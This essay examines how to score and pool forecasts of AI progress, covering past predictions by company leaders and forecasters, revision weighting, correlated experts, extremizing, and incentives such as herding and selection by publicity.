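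Although some developments came earlier than forecast, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

The AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd on company leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and all three by company leaders had failed. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on Olympiad gold.

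Most of the contradiction comes from the scoring. The ledger marks a prediction as missed if it hasn't come true by its deadline, so being a month late counts the same as being decades late, while Todd looks at how late the event was. The ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be typical.

Todd's "slightly" is a little generous, because an event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted. His own FrontierMath forecast was wrong by a factor of at least four in the other direction, since he allowed more than four years for a score that AI nearly reached in 13 months. The leaders still did better by this proportional measure, but they were not close to perfect. An aggregator who uses the leaders' dates could multiply the time remaining by between one and three.

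The *AI 2027* scenario did well too. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. If that continues, an event the scenario places two years away will happen three to ten months late. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

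### Did revisions bring forecasts closer?

The clearest test of a revision comes from a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). In the middle of that period, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. The survey had asked what the best score would be at the end of 2025. It was 40.7%.

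According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Forecasters overreacted slightly, but their new forecast was much more accurate than the old one. An aggregator should have weighted the revision using the earlier formula.

| Revision weight | Error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% too low |
| 0.5 | 10% too low |
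| 0.75 | None |
| 1 | 10% too high |

Accepting the new median in full would have been exactly as accurate as averaging it with the old one. Part of the overreaction wasn't the forecasters' fault, because OpenAI itself reported the 25% figure and Epoch AI later measured o3 at 18.7%. This is only one question, and because it compares earlier respondents with later ones, it can't show how well any one person revised.

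Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the researchers' median forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems moved in the wrong direction, from about 2050 to about 2054, less than two years before OpenAI published its solution. The respondents were not all the same people, so the shift may reflect few individual changes of mind.

In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to later dates, and in 2026 he moved it back toward earlier ones. These revisions can't be scored directly, because AGI on his definition hasn't arrived, but the estimate that progress ran at 70% to 90% of the expected pace allows a rough check. In April 2025 his median was 2028, about 3.2 years away. At the slower pace, that becomes 3.6 to 4.6 years, or late 2028 to late 2029.

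| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Compared with late 2028 to late 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | Slightly early |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | At the late end |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | About a year late |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Inside the range |

By this check, some delay was right in 2025, but Kokotajlo delayed his forecast too much, and his April 2026 revision corrected the mistake. The check assumes that the pace stays constant and that a median should stretch in the same way as a scenario. It also relies on an estimate that Kokotajlo helped make. METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that progress has since accelerated, in which case even mid-2029 may be too late and the January forecast looks further off.

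Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, called the late-2025 moves to later dates healthy signs of a community that updates on evidence. That is fair as a comment on the forecasters' habits, but benchmark progress over the following months was mostly faster than forecast, so the revisions probably made many of those forecasters less accurate.

Members of LEAP have since moved in the right direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the impact that superforecasters expected AI to have by 2040 rose by 0.39 levels on its ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. Superforecasters had been further behind, and the gap between the two groups halved. Both groups may not have moved far enough, however. In the spring survey, they expected AI to manage programming tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey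 closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd reports that he corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. This is encouraging, but he is only one forecaster, assessing his own record.

No published study appears to compare abrupt revisers with steady forecasters on AI questions. The institute has the data to do one, since LEAP asks the same people questions every month and has repeated at least one question. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify LEAP's most accurate members and examine their other beliefs. Until someone also studies how those members revise their forecasts, the best evidence on revision habits is still the geopolitical tournament discussed earlier.

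### Skill or optimism about speed

An aggregator might now give AI experts more weight than superforecasters because the experts did better on the tournament's four AI questions. The experts' probabilities for the four outcomes were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes are independent, these ratios can be multiplied, which gives about 65. An aggregator who had weighted both groups equally would then give the experts about 98% of the weight.

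The four outcomes are not independent. If they are effectively one observation of how fast language models improved, the typical ratio of 2.8 measures the evidence better, and the experts' share is 74%.

Forecasts on the tournament's climate questions suggest that the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about technology generally. For 2024, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists predicted faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The AI and climate specialists were presumably different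 people, so this is evidence about experts as a group and not much about any individual.

Experts haven't always underestimated AI progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. The 421 people in the 2025 survey made errors in both directions. Their median forecast was too high on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified (88%, against an outcome of 80.9%) and too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62%, against an outcome of 82%).

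The timing of a comparison can also bias it. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so we can learn in May that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but we can't learn that one was too high until December. When Todd was writing in October, his revenue forecast, the one most likely to be too high, had not yet resolved. Similarly, we can already judge the forecast of 2054 only because AI got there so early. Armstrong and Sotala's data had the opposite bias, since only predictions that were too early could have resolved by 2012.

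The general pace of progress can substantially affect how forecasters rank. In a hypothetical example, three benchmarks finish the year at 80%, 60% and 40%. Ana forecast 60%, 40% and 20%, and Ben forecast 60% for all three.

| | Ana's mean squared error | Ben's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results | 400 | 267 |
| If every result had been 20 points lower | 0 | 667 |

Ben scores better in the fast year, although only Ana knew which benchmarks were harder. An aggregator can correct for this by subtracting each person's average error before comparing them. Ana then gets a perfect score and Ben gets 267 in either year.

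That correction would go too far for timelines, because a timeline is largely a forecast of the general pace of progress. People who expected fast progress deserve some credit for being right. But they have been right for roughly two or three years, so the aggregator should count the pace as one or two questions rather than several dozen.

### Benchmarks as seed questions

Even a fair score on benchmark questions may not show how well someone predicts when AGI will arrive. Half the people in the 2025 survey expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. This half averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, while those who expected such machines later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.39), so the benchmark scores gave no reason to favor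 either group's timelines when pooling forecasts.

The tournament had a similar result over a longer range. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the coming century. Accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as everyone else did, so they had no shared view that the aggregator could give more weight.

Skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't reliably carry over to other questions about the same year. In the 2025 survey, people could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for AI companies' revenue. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

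Benchmarks also change after people have made their forecasts. The developers of OSWorld, a test of how well AI uses a computer, altered most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first gave the year's best score as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction raised its error from about six points to about 13. A model may also have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could correctly guess missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time. Someone who predicts a high score because they expect models to have seen the questions may be right about the benchmark without any insight into AI's abilities.

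Benchmarks soon become too predictable to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The best MMLU score rose from 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so almost anyone could now forecast next year's result. FrontierMath, at 94%, is nearly as easy to forecast. A new panel would therefore need harder tests than those in existing track records.

Benchmarks are more useful for excluding people than for ranking them. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant across the 38 questions, a far larger gap than any between the groups of participants. Someone who does that badly on near-term questions about AI should probably get little weight in a timeline pool. To rank people who do reasonably well, the aggregator needs seed questions closer to the milestone, such as how much AI speeds up research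 at a given company or what share of a job it can do unaided.

### Questions that a panel settles

Some forecasting questions, including LEAP's question about AGI, avoid benchmarks by asking what people will think. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

Questions that a panel of judges resolves can cover abilities that no test measures, but forecasters need to know the judges to score well on them. Two forecasters may expect the same machines in 2035 and still disagree about whether the panel will call them AGI, because one of them thinks its members will keep raising their standards. The panel's membership may also change by then. A forecaster who knows the panel well can therefore score better than others without knowing more about AI.

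LEAP has also asked what percentage of its members will choose each of slow, moderate and rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. One expert might give that answer because they are sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose rapid however AI develops. Another might give it because they see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every member chooses rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. If the share turns out to be 23%, both get a perfect score, even though the second expert had ruled that result out.

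## Shared evidence, herding and the incentives of prominent experts

When several experts revise at once, the aggregator has to judge how much evidence they have between them. Suppose ten experts all move from 20% to 70% on a milestone arriving by the end of 2030. Each move implies evidence with a Bayes factor of 9.3. If all ten had independent evidence, the Bayes factors would multiply to about five billion, and the milestone would be practically certain. If they all read the same report, the combined factor is still 9.3, and the pooled forecast should be 70%.

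### The effective number of forecasters

The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as that of a correlated group. Suppose each of *n* unbiased forecasters has an expected squared error of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Squaring the sum of their errors gives *n* terms that average σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms that average ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives

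squared error of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For *m* independent forecasters, the squared error of the average is σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) credits this formula to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985).

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
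|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Ten forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. Adding 90 more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

Experts' forecasts are often highly correlated. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five facts, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But forecasts can correlate highly because the forecasters are all good, so these figures may overstate how far experts share the same errors.

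Real panels seem to share errors. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict US economic indicators. The panel's average had only a moderate advantage over its members, while artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members almost every time. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that the survey's pooled forecasts were still useful. They had a mean relative error of about 20%, compared with 31% for a standard statistical model.

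Random mistakes lower the correlation between experts' forecasts, so a low correlation doesn't always mean the experts are independent. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts who use the same facts in the same way become less correlated as their judgments become noisier. An aggregator should therefore look for differences in experts' evidence or methods, not just in their answers.

### When experts have separate evidence

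If experts revise on separate evidence, the pool should usually move further than their average. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts forecast whether tomorrow's flip will be heads. Each starts at 1/2, sees one practice flip land heads, and moves to 2/3.

If they saw the same flip, the right joint forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 3/4. This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of heads after *h* heads in *n* flips as

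(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule represents the starting forecast by adding two imaginary flips, one heads and one tails. Each expert's forecast of 2/3 represents two heads out of three flips. The imaginary flips should count only once when the experts' evidence is combined, so the total is three heads out of four. Averaging the two forecasts counts the imaginary flips twice, which keeps the result too close to 1/2.

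Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from the starting forecast, or prior:

extremized pool = prior + *d* × (average − prior)

For the coin, *d* is 1.5 when the flips are separate and 1 when both experts saw the same one.

Extremizing should move the pooled forecast away from the prior, not towards whichever of 0% and 100% is nearer. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters with separate evidence average 30% for tomorrow, the pooled forecast should be above 30%, even though 30% is closer to 0% than to 100%. For an AI milestone, the pooled forecast made before the new evidence can serve as the prior. If it was 20% and the revised forecasts average 35%, extremizing should raise the new pooled forecast above 35%.

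Partly shared evidence can make even the plain average too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be put in terms of coin flips. Two experts see the same flip land heads, then each sees a private flip, which is heads for one and tails for the other. Their forecasts are 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%. This is too high because it counts the shared head twice. The three flips produced two heads, so the right forecast is 60%.

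The aggregator therefore needs to know how much the evidence overlaps. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) considers an aggregator who doesn't know whether the experts have identical or independent evidence, and who has to choose one value of *d* for both cases. Someone with all the evidence could improve on the prior by a certain amount, and with *n* experts, no choice of *d* can guarantee more than 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of that improvement. This limit is 89% for two experts and 33% for ten. In this idealised example, knowing which case applies would raise it to 100%, so asking experts about their evidence can help far more than choosing a better formula.

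### Grouping revisers by source

The forecasts alone can't show what evidence the experts have. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) gives an example with three clues about an event with a prior probability of 50%. Each clue is right three quarters of the time. One expert sees clues 1 and 2, and the other sees clues 2 and 3. If clues 1 and 3 point to the event and clue 2 points against it, both experts say 50%, but the right forecast is 75%. If every clue is reversed, both still say 50%, but the right forecast is 25%.

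The aggregator should therefore ask each reviser what changed their mind, where they learned it, and what they would forecast without it, then group people who name the same source. For example, everyone who revised in November 2026 mainly because of METR's report, including the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, belongs in one group.

The aggregator averages the forecasts within a group because the members are interpreting the same evidence. A bigger group gives a more reliable interpretation of that evidence but doesn't make the evidence stronger. The aggregator combines the evidence from different groups by multiplying their Bayes factors.

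Suppose ten experts all gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then revised as follows.

| Source | Experts | New forecast | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside report on one AI company | 6 | 50% | 4 |
| New figures on chip production | 3 | 33% | 2 |
| Unpublished results at another company | 1 | 43% | 3 |

With only the first two groups, the combined Bayes factor is 4 × 2 = 8, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Adding the third group raises the factor to 24 and the forecast to 86%. The plain average of the ten new forecasts is 44%, while treating all ten as independent gives over 99.99%.

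The 86% is probably too high, because multiplying Bayes factors assumes that the sources are independent once we know whether the milestone arrives. Even the separate coin flips aren't independent in this sense. Each head on its own doubles the odds that tomorrow's flip lands heads, so multiplying gives 4 to 1, or 80%, instead of the correct 75%. Both flips are evidence about the same coin's bias, and even someone who knew that bias exactly couldn't be sure of tomorrow's flip. Similarly, a company's results and chip production are both partly evidence about the general pace of AI progress.

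One rough correction reuses the formula for the effective number. Lichtendahl and colleagues derive weights of the same form for combining experts, with ρ as the correlation between the experts' information instead of their errors. For odds, the correction is to raise each group's Bayes factor to the power 1/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of groups.

| Correlation between the three groups' information | Combined Bayes factor | Pooled forecast |
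|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 42% |

The aggregator has to guess the correlation, so it is better to report the range than to choose one row and hide the assumption.

Each group should also include people who saw the evidence and didn't revise. If four more experts had read the outside report and stayed at 20%, the report's average Bayes factor would be 2.3 instead of 4. Assuming the groups are independent, the pooled forecast would then be 78% instead of 86%.

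Someone who works at an AI company may have seen results that nobody else in the pool has. Those results are new evidence, so forecasts based on them should form their own group. But ten employees who saw the same results still form one group, and outsiders may be unable to check what they report. If an employee can't describe the evidence, the aggregator could run the calculation with and without it and report both answers.

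An expert who has reinterpreted public data has a new argument but no new data. If the other forecasters have already used that data, multiplying in another Bayes factor for the expert's revision would count the data twice. It is better to send everyone the argument and ask for new forecasts. Forecasters who hadn't thought of it can revise, and those who had already rejected it can explain why.

### What experts gain from a revision

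Experts may also have reasons to publish something other than their honest forecast. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares honest forecasters with others who want either to seem well informed or to win a contest.

Suppose the consensus date for a milestone is 2040, and an expert has equally reliable private evidence that points to 2030. An honest expert gives both equal weight and says 2035.

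An expert who wants to seem well informed may give a forecast closer to the consensus than their real expectation. Suppose the consensus is 2040 and the expert's private evidence points to 2030. Weighting the two equally, the expert expects 2035. An audience that assumes honesty would take a forecast of 2035 to mean that the private evidence pointed to 2030. The expert would look better informed if the evidence seemed to have pointed to 2035, and so says 2037.5. If the audience knows about this incentive, the shifted forecast no longer misleads them, and experts can credibly communicate only something vaguer, such as "early" or "late".

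In a contest that rewards only the closest forecast, the expert has a reason to exaggerate. Most rivals stay near the consensus, so an unusual forecast has less competition if it is right. With many contestants, the expert gives the private evidence about 62% weight and forecasts 2033.8.

Forecasters may also copy each other. *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) describes an earlier model by Scharfstein and Stein in which talented people tend to receive the same information and so agree. A later forecaster may then copy the first one to look talented.

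Experts can also hide a change of mind to protect their reputations. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who wants to seem quick to learn. At first, the manager exaggerates changes, because a large change suggests good information. Later, the manager becomes unwilling to make large changes, because they suggest that earlier decisions were wrong.

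| Motive | Early reviser | Late reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the first forecaster | Reports their own evidence | Repeats the first forecast |
| Seeming well informed | Stays too close to the old consensus | Stays too close to the new consensus |
| Winning a contest | Moves too far from the old consensus | Moves too far from the new consensus |
| Seeming quick to learn | Exaggerates, if new to the subject | Hides changes, if long established |

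(Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts all forecast at the same time, so the middle two rows extend their results to experts who revise in turn. In the last row, early and late refer to a person's career, not to who revises first.)

For AI timelines, Prendergast and Stole's model seems the most relevant, because its audience never sees the outcome. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the pull towards the consensus depends on the audience being able to check forecasts against something, such as the outcome or other people's forecasts, and it weakens when there is little prior information to form a consensus. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory test in which people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

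If this is right, an aggregator should be more suspicious of a newcomer's dramatic revision than of an established expert's, because the established expert had a reason to hide the change and may still be understating it.

Li's model gives another reason not to punish changes of mind. An adviser makes two reports, the second with better information. If talented advisers' information improves faster than mediocre advisers', talented advisers are more willing to change their answer. A mediocre adviser may gamble on repeating the old answer, because being right both times brings the greatest reward. When the stakes are high enough, a change of mind becomes a sign of ability. But if mediocre advisers' information improves faster, both types hide their changes of mind and the second report becomes useless.

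Li also shows why aggregators should record forecasts when experts make them. An adviser who gives both reports at the end can give the final answer twice, leaving no evidence of what they thought earlier. An expert who recalls an old timeline years later can likewise give their current one instead.

Some experts also want to influence decisions. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models this kind of bias alongside reputation and contests. Company leaders have the incentive to hype AI mentioned earlier, and campaigners may benefit from early dates, which make regulation seem urgent. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or slowdown in the same post as their 2027 forecast. This doesn't show that the forecast is biased, since people who honestly expect dangerous AI in 2027 would also want a pause.

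### Evidence from economic forecasters

Studies of professional forecasters don't consistently support any one of these models. The best test of copying comes from a Bloomberg survey in which about 75 forecasters predicted US inflation from 2007 to 2014. They could revise at any time and see one another's latest forecasts, with the institutions' names attached. *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates* (Giacomini, Skreta and Turén, 2018) found no sign of herding in the survey. A model in which forecasters moved towards the consensus predicted less disagreement than there was.

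In the same survey, only 40% to 50% of forecasters revised in a typical month. At every stage, the average forecast of those who had just revised was more accurate than the average of those who hadn't. This supports giving weight to recent revisions, although AI forecasters have nothing as regular as the official figures that inflation forecasters receive every month.

Earlier studies of herding had mixed results. Giacomini and colleagues cite one study that ruled it out, one that found it among forecasters at banks and industrial companies, and one by Lamont that found it among younger and less experienced forecasters. Lamont's result fits the idea that people without an established reputation stay close to the consensus, but is the opposite of what Prendergast and Stole predict about newcomers.

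There is also evidence that forecasters exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies in which high forecasts tended to be too high and low forecasts too low, as their contest model predicts. They also cite a finding that financial analysts who publish late tend to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. A late revision that goes beyond everyone else's may therefore reflect new evidence but go too far in response to it.

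Since the general evidence is mixed, an aggregator should test for exaggeration in each expert's own record. Suppose that, on resolved questions about quantities, an expert's forecasts differed from the group's by 10 points on average, while the outcomes differed from the group's by only 5 points on average in the same direction. Halving the expert's distance from the group would have removed the exaggeration. The test needs many resolved questions, and it may miss experts who exaggerate about AGI but forecast next month's benchmark scores honestly.

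Agreement among experts is not a reliable sign that they are right, whatever their motives. Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) found that agreement among experts didn't predict how well their panel performed. But Reia and Fontanari found that economists' pooled errors tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more, so disagreement may be a sign that a question is hard.

### Selection by publicity

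A journalist has a story when a famous expert moves a forecast by ten years, but not when 50 others look at the same evidence and keep theirs. A pool built from news reports will therefore contain too many people who have revised their forecasts.

Suppose 100 experts start at 20%. After a new development, ten move to 70%, while the other 90 consider it and stay at 20%. The average forecast is now 25%. If the press reports eight of the ten revisions and nine of the 90 unchanged forecasts, a pool built from those reports gives 44%, which is 19 points too high even if every expert is quoted accurately.

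An aggregator who knew these reporting rates could correct the error. The news reports 80% of revisions and 10% of unchanged forecasts, so giving each reported unchanged forecast eight times the weight of a reported revision brings the average back to 25%. In practice nobody knows the rates, because unchanged forecasts that go unreported leave no record.

Publicity may also encourage revisions. Bloomberg doesn't pay or rank its forecasters by accuracy, but its survey manager told Giacomini and colleagues that active participants are more likely to appear in its news stories. An AI expert who wants attention has a similar reason to keep publishing new dates.

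The remedy is a fixed panel whose members the organizer chooses before the news arrives. The organizer asks all of them the same question on fixed dates and treats "no change" as an answer. Economists have long run surveys like this. The ones that Giacomini and colleagues list have 40 to 60 participants and take place monthly, quarterly or twice a year. Some publish forecasters' names, which may encourage accuracy, while others keep forecasters anonymous so that they can be honest without fear of embarrassment. A panel on AI timelines could publish forecasts under permanent code names, which would protect the members but still let the organizer score them.

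A fixed panel costs more than collecting quotations, and some of the most prominent experts will refuse to join. Members also drop out, and if those who leave are the ones whose forecasts haven't changed, the panel will over-represent experts who revised theirs, just as quotations do. The organizer should therefore report how many members didn't answer and what they last forecast.

The other drawback is delay. A panel that answers every January and July would not have responded to METR's November 2026 report until January. The organizer can hold an extra round after a major event, but has to ask every member, including those who have said nothing in public.
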